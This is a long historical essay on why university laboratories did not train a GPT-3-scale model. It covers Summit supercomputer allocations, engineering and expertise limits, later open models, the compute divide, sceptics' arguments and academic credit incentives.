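### GPT-3 on the Summit supercomputer

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the fastest computer in the world when it opened in 2018. Atchley (2018), in *Summit Architecture Overview*, describes 4,608 linked computers, called nodes, with six V100 GPUs in each. Lambda had based its estimate for GPT-3 on the same chip. At the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations a second, the whole machine could do

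27,648 × 125 × 10^12 = 3.46 × 10^18 operations a second.

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23. With every GPU running at 30% of full speed, Summit would have finished in three and a half days. (Oak Ridge's own figure for the peak is slightly lower, 3.3 × 10^18, which would add about 5% to the time.)

But no research team could expect to have Summit to itself for days. Oak Ridge allocated time on it in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, awarded the largest share, 60% of the available time. INCITE (2024) lists 39 projects that received time on Summit for 2020, with awards ranging from 110,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours.

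| Share of full speed achieved | Time on all of Summit | Node-hours for GPT-3 | 2020 awards at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 days | 388,000 | 28 of 39 |
| 20% | 5.3 days | 581,000 | 11 of 39 |
| 10% | 10.5 days | 1.16 million | none |

The Department of Energy's average award was about 495,000 node-hours, or 3.0 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 3.1 million Lambda estimated for training GPT-3. At Lambda's price, the average award was worth about $4.5 million.

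Some of these awards went to a single professor. Sharon Glotzer of the University of Michigan, the only investigator named on her project, received 800,000 node-hours to study how crystals form. That would have been enough to train GPT-3 with the hardware running at 15% of its full speed. Ron Dror at Stanford received 690,000 for drug design, and Zhihong Lin at the University of California, Irvine, received 600,000 for fusion research.

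Professors' lack of authority over their departments' computers therefore doesn't fully explain why university laboratories didn't train GPT-3. Professors in physics, chemistry and biology didn't need their colleagues to give up computers, because a national committee could give one person's project millions of dollars' worth of computing, and did so every year.

### Whether a language model could have won the time

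*In its 15th year, INCITE advances open science with supercomputer grants* (2019), from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that ran Summit, explains that INCITE's computing time was free and that researchers anywhere in the world could apply. Applicants requested more than three times the hours available. Over four months, ten panels of experts, one for each scientific discipline, judged the proposals. Each computing centre also checked whether the applicants' code was ready to run on such a large machine, and a committee then made the final choice.

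None of INCITE's 2020 awards was for a language model. The only computer science project, led by Robert Patton of Oak Ridge, received 250,000 node-hours for neural networks that analyse images from microscopes and cancer tissue. But INCITE's manager, Judith Hill, welcomed the "several fundamental deep-learning proposals" that had arrived that year, and OLCF's *U.S. Department of Energy's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2021* (2020) explicitly invited machine learning projects.

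Timing was a more serious problem. INCITE announced its 2020 awards in November 2019 after four months of review, so applicants must have written their proposals by that summer. A professor who wanted to train a model of GPT-3's size could have cited GPT-2 and Baidu's curves, but OpenAI would not publish its scaling laws for another half a year. The proposal would have asked for about a hundred times GPT-2's compute, with no assurance that the result would be useful. A team that waited for the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 could have applied in the next round, which had opened in April, and started training in 2021. A panel might have approved either proposal, but the technical reviewers would also have wanted evidence that the code worked on thousands of GPUs.

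A second Department of Energy programme, ALCC, favoured risky simulations in fields related to energy. It was easier to get into, accepting 60 of 96 proposals in 2020–21, according to NERSC, another of the department's computing centres. But its awards were smaller. OLCF reported that 31 teams shared 5.87 million node-hours on Summit, an average of 189,000 each. That is about half of what GPT-3 would have needed at 30% of full speed.

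By 2022 the reviewers were certainly willing. In June of that year Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, proposed using Summit for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-3. *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, the project's website, records an award of 5.9 million GPU-hours. That is nearly a million node-hours, within about 1% of the largest Summit award for 2020, and would have been enough to train GPT-3 with the GPUs running at 12% of full speed. One of Rish's partners was EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers that Leahy had helped to found. In *INCITE 2023 Award*, a member of the collective says that grants like this let it keep training and releasing large models.

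The partners divided their computing time among smaller models. In the spring of 2023 they trained one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, as Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) announced. Training both on a trillion tokens each took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 had used. Small models were a sensible choice by then, since other researchers could run them on their own computers. The award doesn't show what a panel would have done in 2019, because by 2022 large language models were known to work.

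### Splitting a model across hundreds of chips

Each of Summit's GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. Training takes about eight times as much memory, because the software also keeps more precise copies of the parameters and a record of recent adjustments. The total is 2.8 terabytes, so engineers would have had to divide the model across at least 175 GPUs, or 30 nodes. Those GPUs would have had to exchange results constantly, and a poor division would have left most of them waiting.

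Most AI software of the time used a simpler method, which put a full copy of the model on every GPU, gave each copy different text, and averaged the resulting adjustments. This works on thousands of GPUs as long as the model fits on one.

A team led from the Technical University of Munich did this on Summit. In *ProtTrans*, Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues (2020) trained language models on protein sequences, treating each amino acid as a token. The models could then help predict a protein's structure and its location in the cell. The team trained two of them on Summit, using 936 nodes at once, a fifth of the machine. Each training step was slightly slower on two nodes than on one, but hardly any slower on 936 than on two. Based on the published settings, the larger model, with 562 million parameters, took about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly as much as GPT-2.

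The team had many practical problems even at that size. The model barely fitted on a GPU, even with IBM software that moved part of it into the node's main memory. Training became unstable when they used the fastest, least precise arithmetic, so they kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Oak Ridge's licence for the IBM program that linked the GPUs covered at most 954 nodes. Their original program for converting the protein data into the right format would have taken seven and a half months on the largest collection, so they rewrote it to run on another Oak Ridge cluster, where it finished in under two days.

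The project's largest model, ProtT5-XXL, had 11 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, name it as the largest model of its type from an academically led team and say that Oak Ridge's supercomputers trained it. The settings that Elnaggar and colleagues published show otherwise. They trained it on a Google TPU machine with 1,024 cores, where they could split the model 32 ways. It has the same design as Google's T5, so the same rule of three FLOP per parameter per token applies:

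3 × 11 billion × 2.3 trillion = 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, which is a lot for a university-led project. But Google owned the machine, and Llion Jones, a Google researcher who had helped invent the Transformer, co-wrote the paper.

By early 2020, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's new DeepSpeed could split a model across GPUs, but neither company had announced a model larger than Turing-NLG. Nvidia's researchers did not explain until April 2021 how to combine different ways of splitting a model over thousands of GPUs. A university team that won time on Summit for 2020 would have had to work out much of this itself.

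### Who knew how to do it

According to rough estimates made in 2022 from a comparison of projects similar to GPT-3, the core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of more than a billion parameters. About 40% of its members would work on infrastructure, keeping the machines busy and the software running, and the rest would work on the model. With $10 million for computing, four people with that experience could probably have repeated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $2 million, only the best company laboratories could have done it, because that budget left almost no money for failed runs.

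These numbers are judgements based on a few cases, but they show how skill and money can substitute for each other. An inexperienced team wastes compute on crashes, bad settings and idle GPUs. On Summit, a team that reached 30% of full speed could have trained GPT-3 with a smaller-than-average award, while one that reached only 10% could not have done it even with the largest award on the list.

In early 2020 very few people at universities had trained a model with more than a billion parameters. Leahy and the two Brown students had each done it once. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams, and that universities seldom employ engineers to look after large clusters. OpenAI had six people doing that work for GPT-3.

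Reproducing GPT-3 was hard even for Meta, a rich company that had the GPT-3 paper to work from. It published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Hardware failures forced the core team of about 11 people to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, someone had to notice the fault, find the bad machine and decide how far back in the training to resume.

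A university could have taught people to train models like GPT-3, given time. But the quickest way for a researcher to learn was to join one of the few companies already doing it.

### Attempts after GPT-3

Later projects outside the large companies show which of these limits gave way first.

| Model | Who trained it | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
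| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 21 | 20 billion | less than a third |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 26 | 176 billion | 1.2 times |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 27 | 130 billion | about equal |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 64 | 70 billion | 20 times |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and wanted to build a version of GPT-3 that anyone could download. They had no employer, no grant and little experience beyond projects like Leahy's. Within a year they had trained a model with 6 billion parameters on borrowed TPUs. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then lent them 96 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs, and in February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, built with Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. By then they had acquired much of the skill that universities lacked in 2020, but they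 never made their copy of GPT-3, largely because nobody lent them enough GPUs.

BigScience had the GPUs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project and did much of the engineering, and about a thousand researchers, many of them academics, took part. French state agencies contributed more than $3 million worth of computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The resulting model, BLOOM, trained for three and a half months on 384 A100s and read 366 billion tokens:

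6 × 176 billion × 366 billion = 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

BLOOM was therefore slightly larger than GPT-3 in both parameters and compute. It generally did worse on English tests, perhaps because its training text covered 46 languages. The project showed that a public machine could train a model of this size, and that a government would let one project use hundreds of its GPUs for months. The project also needed a company to organise it and two more years of progress in chips and software. An A100 does up to 312 trillion operations a second, two and a half times as many as a V100, and BigScience's A100s had five times as much memory as the V100s in Summit.

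In China, Tsinghua University came closest to training a model like GPT-3 as a university. Its researchers trained GLM-130B with Zhipu AI, a start-up that had grown out of their laboratory. Training the 130-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3. Zhipu paid for the GPUs, so Tsinghua too relied on a company for the machines.

Two technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, with no such partner in charge. They trained it on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By September 2025, universities with a national supercomputer could train a model with twenty times GPT-3's compute and publish everything about it.

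In April 2024, seventeen months before Apertus, Meta released Llama 3, which had the same number of parameters and about the same amount of training text. That July, it released a model that had taken six times as much compute. Similarly, BLOOM appeared in 2022, three months after Google's PaLM, which had used six to seven times as much compute.

A large public supercomputer does not automatically lead to a large model. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has Aurora, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world. ALCF's *AuroraGPT* describes a pilot project there to build models for science, and reports a training run for a model with 7 billion parameters. If the "2T" in that model's name stands for two trillion tokens, the run took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Switzerland decided to use much of its new machine for one model, but a US national laboratory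 has many other users to serve.

### The universities' falling share

Researchers call the gap between companies' and universities' computing resources the compute divide. Besiroglu and colleagues measured it using 650 notable machine learning models, chosen mainly for their citations, results or historical importance. They counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s. By the early 2020s, their share was about 10%, and teams working only for companies produced 81% in 2022.

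Universities' share of large models could fall even if their models did not shrink, because the standard for "large" rose every year and companies raised it much faster than universities could follow. The decline began before GPT-3, as company teams had led in large models since 2017. About a fifth of the large models since 2012, including ProtT5, came from collaborations between universities and companies.

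The gap is widest for language models and other models that learn from unlabelled data. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies produced 16 on their own and academic institutions one. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of purely academic teams. About 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before.

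Besiroglu and colleagues blame a lack of funding, engineers and access to large clusters. They also say that academics have more varied interests and may gain little scientifically from pushing a familiar method further. Some professors with access to a machine like Summit would therefore still have used it for other research.

Most university laboratories could not have trained GPT-3. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), asking what computing resources they could use for a single project. Respondents could typically use between one and eight GPUs for a few days, or for a few weeks if they were lucky. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several nodes, which rules out training large models no matter how long the researcher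 can wait. One professor at an American college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected to share 10,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs with the country's other universities. The percentages are rough because the team recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, and people unhappy with their equipment may have been more likely to respond.

EleutherAI had trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated from their measurements that four A100s could repeat the training in 41 days, or in 18 days with careful tuning, which would use less than half of EleutherAI's GPU time. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, so a well-equipped laboratory could now train a model not much smaller than GPT-2.

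They also timed a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, which would take 32 days to train on eight H100s, the best GPUs in the study. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about the same number of tokens. So even four years after GPT-3, the same eight GPUs would have needed more than two years to train it, and they did not have enough memory to hold it in any case.

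## What sceptics said and how academic credit treated the work

Many language researchers doubted that a program trained to predict text could come to understand it, whatever its size. They therefore saw little reason to train a much larger language model, even if they had enough computing power. The way universities reward research also discouraged such work, because it favours new ideas from small teams, and OpenAI had taken a known design and made it bigger.

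### What academics doubted

University researchers took up pre-training in large numbers by fine-tuning BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Google published it in October 2018, four months after GPT-1, and anyone could download it. By 2020 the study of what BERT had learned was a subfield, nicknamed BERTology. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) objected strongly to claims that such models understood language, but they acknowledged that records on language tasks were improving significantly every year, often because of better pre-trained models.

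Both views won honours that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference. ACL (2020) gave an honourable mention to a paper on continuing pre-training with specialised text, and awarded its prize for the best paper on the year's theme to Bender and Koller. So doubt about pre-trained models was not widespread at universities. Academics mostly doubted that making the models larger would lead to understanding.

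Some of the doubters worked outside universities. Musk reportedly called an early OpenAI language program stupid, and DeepMind's founders believed that a machine had to act in a world to know what words referred to. On the other side, *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who also worked at Google. Extrapolating from GPT-3's performance, the essay has him say, the answer to life, the universe and everything is 4.398 trillion parameters. (That is 2^42, after the 42 in Douglas Adams's novel.)

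### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made the most careful case that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the dispute began in 2018 with a blog post, a response and a long argument on Twitter.

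Bender and Koller start from two definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. They write this relation as

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that the expression can evoke. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A language model's training text contains an enormous number of examples of e but no examples of i. They conclude that no quantity of text can teach a model the relation between the two.

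They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict what one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus can only send the sort of praise it has seen follow similar messages. Finally a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any object.

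Another of their examples uses computer code, where nobody needs to guess at a speaker's intentions. Suppose a model learns from all the correct Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. They write that it would be unfair to ask this model what a program will output, because the training data lacks the necessary information. They add that children do not learn languages from exposure alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio.

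The main reply to this argument is that people write about the world, so their text contains a lot of information about it. Bender and Koller considered a version of this reply, in which a model might learn what programs do from the unit tests in code on GitHub. These tests specify the correct output of a program for a given input. They agreed that this could work, but only if developers had equipped the model to recognise and interpret the tests. That condition looks unnecessary. A model predicting the next token of a unit test will have a lower loss if it can work out the correct output, and nobody has to tell it what a unit test is. The same applies to sums in ordinary text.

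They argued from principle, but they also made a testable prediction. In December 2019 they asked a mid-sized GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They argued that this problem was beyond any pure language model, not just GPT-2. By the time ACL published their paper in July 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add three-digit numbers with useful accuracy.

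If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a system that has only processed text lacks that link, however good its answers are. No test result can refute that definition. But once the argument rests only on the definition, it no longer implies that such a system will fail any particular task.

Bender and Koller's argument has also become harder to test on current models. By 2026 the leading models learned from images and people's judgements of their answers as well as from text, and the two researchers had always accepted that such additions could teach a model some meaning.

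### Fluent answers without a model of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, relied more on experiments. He described them in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He praised GPT-2's grammar, its ability to stay on topic and its tolerance of typing errors. But when he described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Cleveland would speak fluent Spanish. GPT-2 answered about 20.6% of his small set of test questions correctly.

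Ilya Sutskever had told the *New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Gary Marcus thought this was a basic mistake, because people can understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience, he argued, may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood the line. Marcus believed that understanding a story means keeping track of who did what, where things are and what caused what, and that GPT-2 could not do this reliably.

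Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old philosophical idea that a mind can learn almost everything from experience, with very little built in. He wrote that the idea had been given every advantage and had failed, so it was time to consider investing in other approaches. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, he proposed one that combined machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning (Marcus, 2020).

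This was the most direct argument against OpenAI's bet made while the bet was under way. Its weak point was the claim that the method had already been given every advantage. Marcus wrote that billions of dollars had gone into systems like GPT-2, but GPT-2's final training run had cost about $43,000. Four months after his essay, OpenAI published a model trained with roughly a hundred times as much compute.

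People later tried Marcus's old questions on GPT-3, which handled them well. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes this as a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new model fails at some simple task and says the task requires real intelligence. A larger model then succeeds, and the critics find a slightly harder task.

Marcus did find harder tasks, with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them research access to GPT-3 despite repeated requests, so a colleague who had access ran their tests. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, report that GPT-3 continued a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, "You are now dead." In its continuation of another story, a lawyer with stained trousers decided to wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis judged that a hundred times more training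 data had helped "but only a bit". By the figures in Marcus's two essays, however, the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold, while the training data had grown only about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes.

Marcus and Davis conceded that rewording a question often helped. When they made the juice problem a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. Its admirers took such cases as proof that the model had the knowledge and needed only the right prompt. Marcus and Davis replied that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is a better argument than the claim that GPT-3 had no knowledge of the world, because a system that answers one wording correctly and another dangerously is unreliable even if it has the knowledge.

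*Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (March 2022) retried some earlier prompts and treated the improvement in the answers as suspicious. One question that had once produced nonsense now brought the same sensible answer every time. An ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had by then fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people and on people's ratings of its output, and had made this version, InstructGPT, the default. Because of that fine-tuning, the improvement between 2020 and 2022 is not clear evidence that larger models perform better.

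Marcus accepted part of the criticism. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

Later models can do most of what he said such models could not. By 2026 they easily answered questions about trophies and cookies, and they could write long working programs, which requires keeping track of many objects at once. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since models still sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. He can also point out that today's systems use calculators, search engines and other conventional software, which makes them more of a hybrid than GPT-3 was. But they are still built around a large pre-trained network, and he had suggested looking elsewhere.

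### Cost, bias and secrecy

In March 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. Bender discusses the paper and the octopus thought experiment in the Weights & Biases interview *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*.

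Some sceptics mostly raised objections that better performance would not answer, because a very capable model can still be expensive, biased or secret. They pointed out that training the models used a great deal of energy and money, which put the work out of reach of poorer institutions. Text from the web over-represents some groups and contains plenty of abuse, and collecting more of it does not guarantee a fairer sample. The collections were also too large for anyone to check or document. Readers were likely to imagine a mind behind fluent text, and researchers who chased size had less time for other ideas.

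*The Scaling Hypothesis* answers the objection to cost by arguing that GPT-3 was expensive for machine learning but cheap compared with large scientific or military projects, and that the trained model needed only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity to produce 100 pages. The essay also argues that engineers find it easier to make something efficient after it exists. Engineers did make later models more efficient, and Chinchilla beat a model four times its size. But developers used much of the saving for larger training runs. Even the Swiss universities' Apertus took far more compute than GPT-3, so the objection to total cost is stronger now than when Bender and Gebru made it.

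OpenAI had measured bias in how GPT-3 wrote about race, gender and religion, and published the unflattering results. Later fine-tuning made models much less likely to produce abuse. It also gave more influence to the people who write and rate the training examples, so it is still unsettled whose views a model reflects.

The complaint about secrecy has held up best. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor the contents of its training data, though OpenAI had described both for GPT-3. The Swiss universities published everything about Apertus, so companies that withhold these details do so by choice, not because their models are large.

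### What language researchers believed in 2022

Published arguments show what a few prominent critics thought. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the wider field from May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about six months before ChatGPT. People who work on natural language processing (NLP) said whether they agreed with 32 statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

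In all, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the association's publications since 2019, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
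| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. A large majority doubted that scaling would be enough, but the average respondent thought the field was almost evenly split. If young researchers shared this impression, both sceptics and students who wanted to train larger models would have greatly overestimated support for scaling.

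The statement that 17% agreed with covers "any important real-world problem" in the field and allows for all the computing and data that could exist this century, so somebody could have predicted every one of GPT-3's successes and still disagreed. 57% of respondents thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, and the even split over understanding shows that Bender and Koller did not represent the whole field. But half of the respondents believed that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which GPT-3 did not have.

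The share of respondents who saw too much focus on scale, 72%, is a better guide to how academics wanted to spend their time. Part of their objection may have been to the companies that trained the models. Respondents who thought the field was too focused on scale also tended to think private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43). Overall, 74% thought firms had too much influence and 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, so many held both views.

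The sample was not representative. Researchers in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Michael and colleagues also did not ask respondents what they had believed in 2019. Opinion was probably more sceptical before GPT-3 than after it, but there is no comparable survey to confirm this.

### How a doctoral student earns credit

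Even a student who believed in scaling had to think about a career. In machine learning, students make their names mainly through papers at a handful of annual conferences. Supervisors and future employers pay most attention to a student's first-author papers, because the first author has normally done most of the work. NeurIPS (2020), one of the leading conferences, accepted 1,898 of the 9,467 papers it received that year, about one in five. A doctorate lasts perhaps five years, so with those odds several modest projects are safer than one enormous one.

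In the summer of 2016, Sam Work interviewed twelve researchers at universities and companies for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). One, who had moved to a company, said that business interests affected the direction of research less than academic life had, because in academia "you're always under pressure to produce the next paper". Academics also needed enough papers for their next funding application. Another interviewee complained that reviewers rejected papers for not including tests on Atari games, which DeepMind had made fashionable. Twelve people recruited through one another cannot represent a field, but they describe incentives that most academics would recognise.

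Building a very large model fits these incentives badly. It takes a big team many months and may produce a single paper, which can list only one person first. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Six other papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at NeurIPS and ACL in 2020 had between two and seven, and fewer than four on average. David Luan, formerly of OpenAI, describes the years up to 2017 as a time when "you and your three best friends" could write a paper that changed the world.

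The GPT-3 team published a list of who had done what, which helps, but a list cannot give thirty people the credit of a first author. A company can reward the same work with pay and promotion. Luan also told Latent Space that much of what people learn from training the largest models is never published and would be hard to turn into a normal academic paper. A student could spend a year learning to use hundreds of GPUs efficiently and have very little to put on a CV.

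Reviewers also look for novelty, and there was little in GPT-2's design. Luan remembers working on the paper with Alec Radford, its lead author. The section describing the model was about a paragraph long, because the model was a standard Transformer with a few changes. Luan says they expected the field's veterans to hate it, complain of "no novelty" and ask why anyone had done the work. He was speaking years later, is proud of having ignored such complaints, and does not mention a reviewer who made them. OpenAI published the paper on its own website.

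In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, Jonathan Godwin says reviewers often mark papers about engineering as a "clear reject" for lack of novelty. He gives no figures, and he had to correct a mistake in the essay about GPT-3's acceptance at major conferences.

Reviewers rewarded more than novelty. If 88% of language researchers thought the field cared too much about test scores, a model that set records should have had a good chance of acceptance. But a student who set a record through size alone could expect a company with more GPUs to break it within months. University researchers who worked on large models or scaling usually had something else to offer, such as the MIT group's forecasting formula or the work on machine-written news by the Seattle team behind Grover.

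### How reviewers received GPT-3

OpenAI published no blog post when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes "remarkably little interest from researchers". Interest grew once people outside the company could try the model. According to Marcus and Davis, hundreds of media outlets had written about it by August.

The four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues disagreed about its contribution. One called it "seminal" and recommended it for the best-paper award. Another praised the results but noted that GPT-2 had already used the method of putting a task into the prompt. A third thought that either large models could reach a surprising level of reasoning just by processing data or the field's tests were too easy. This reviewer also pointed out that hardly anyone outside a few rich industrial laboratories could reproduce the work.

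The fourth reviewer came closest to the complaint Luan had expected. The reviewer wrote that better results were not very surprising when the model had more parameters, data and computing, and that the paper suffered from "a lack of scientific contributions and insights". Even so, the reviewer thought the experiments and engineering effort justified acceptance.

In December GPT-3 won one of the conference's three best-paper awards. The award committee began with the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, so the reviewers had placed GPT-3 in about the top 0.3%. NeurIPS (2020) called it "a very surprising result" that a language model could do so well on many tasks with no additional training. The committee also honoured two theoretical papers, one by three authors and one by four, all at universities. Academics therefore recognised GPT-3's success even though its design was not novel.

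This was little help to a student choosing a project in 2019. The committee rewarded GPT-3 for learning tasks from examples in its input, and nobody could have promised that result, because the scaling formulas predicted loss, not abilities. If the loss had fallen as predicted but the ability had not appeared, the team would have had an old design, a slightly better predictor of text and a bill of several million dollars. The fourth reviewer's objection would then have been hard to answer. OpenAI's engineers would still have been paid, but a doctoral student might have spent two of five years on the project and been listed as twentieth author on a single paper.

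## How long the bet took and why it came when it did

OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 23 months later. An American doctorate takes about five years, so a student who enrolled when GPT-1 came out would have been less than halfway through when GPT-3 was published. The bet did not require unusual patience, but it did depend on timing, because GPT-3 would have cost more than a hundred times as much a few years earlier.

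### The wait between results

| Date | Result | Months since the previous result | Spending that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A neuron that tracks sentiment | – | GPT-1, about $8,600 |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 14 | GPT-2, about $43,000 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 8 | Microsoft's $1 billion |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | 11 | GPT-3, $3 million to $9 million |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 4 | Larger models and a commercial service |

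Any of the first four results could have ended the work. If GPT-1 had failed to beat older systems, OpenAI would have lost a month on one machine. If the largest GPT-2 had done no better than the smallest, there would have been little reason to train a bigger one, and the final training runs up to then had cost about $52,000. The scaling experiments were OpenAI's last chance to stop before it spent millions. OpenAI has not published when GPT-3's training began, but Microsoft's cluster was not ready until around the turn of the year, and by then the researchers must have had most of their scaling curves.

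Spending on language models rose only after a result had justified it. Altman had begun looking for investors before GPT-1 appeared, but those investors were backing a laboratory with several projects. Microsoft committed a much larger sum after seeing GPT-2.

GPT-3 came about two years after GPT-1, so an ordinary three-year NSF grant would have covered that period, although it could not have paid to train GPT-3.

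### Whether the patience began earlier

One could date the bet from December 2015, when the founders set up OpenAI. By that count it took 53 months, nearly as long as a doctorate. On this view, the founders believed in computing power from the start, and the Dota project sustained that belief until language models were ready.

The emails from the trial only partly support this. Sutskever came to favor big clusters only by June 2017, 35 months before GPT-3, and he was then arguing for large experiments in general and Dota in particular. John Schulman, another co-founder, remembers early OpenAI as "maybe even like an academic group", according to TeamDay's online interview summary, *John Schulman*.

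OpenAI's donors did not wait years for results either, since the first Dota victory came in 2017 and the robot hand a year later. They did tolerate a good deal of work that led nowhere. Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the whole field's turn to games, which OpenAI shared, was "a misstep". A company that can drop a failed project and keep its staff has an advantage over a student who must write a thesis about one, but tolerating failed projects is different from waiting a long time for a single idea to work.

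University researchers have persisted with an idea for longer than OpenAI had to. Hinton's group at Toronto worked on neural networks for many years before most of the field took them up. Karpathy, who began his career near that group, recalls neural networks as "a niche little subject on the side".

### What had to exist first

Before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one position at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates from published results that the Transformer needed about a seventh as much compute as older designs to reach the same loss, with a range from a third to a forty-sixth. Other improvements were halving the compute needed about every eight months, so the Transformer was worth nearly two years of progress. At that ratio, GPT-3's $4.6 million training run would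 have cost about $33 million without it.

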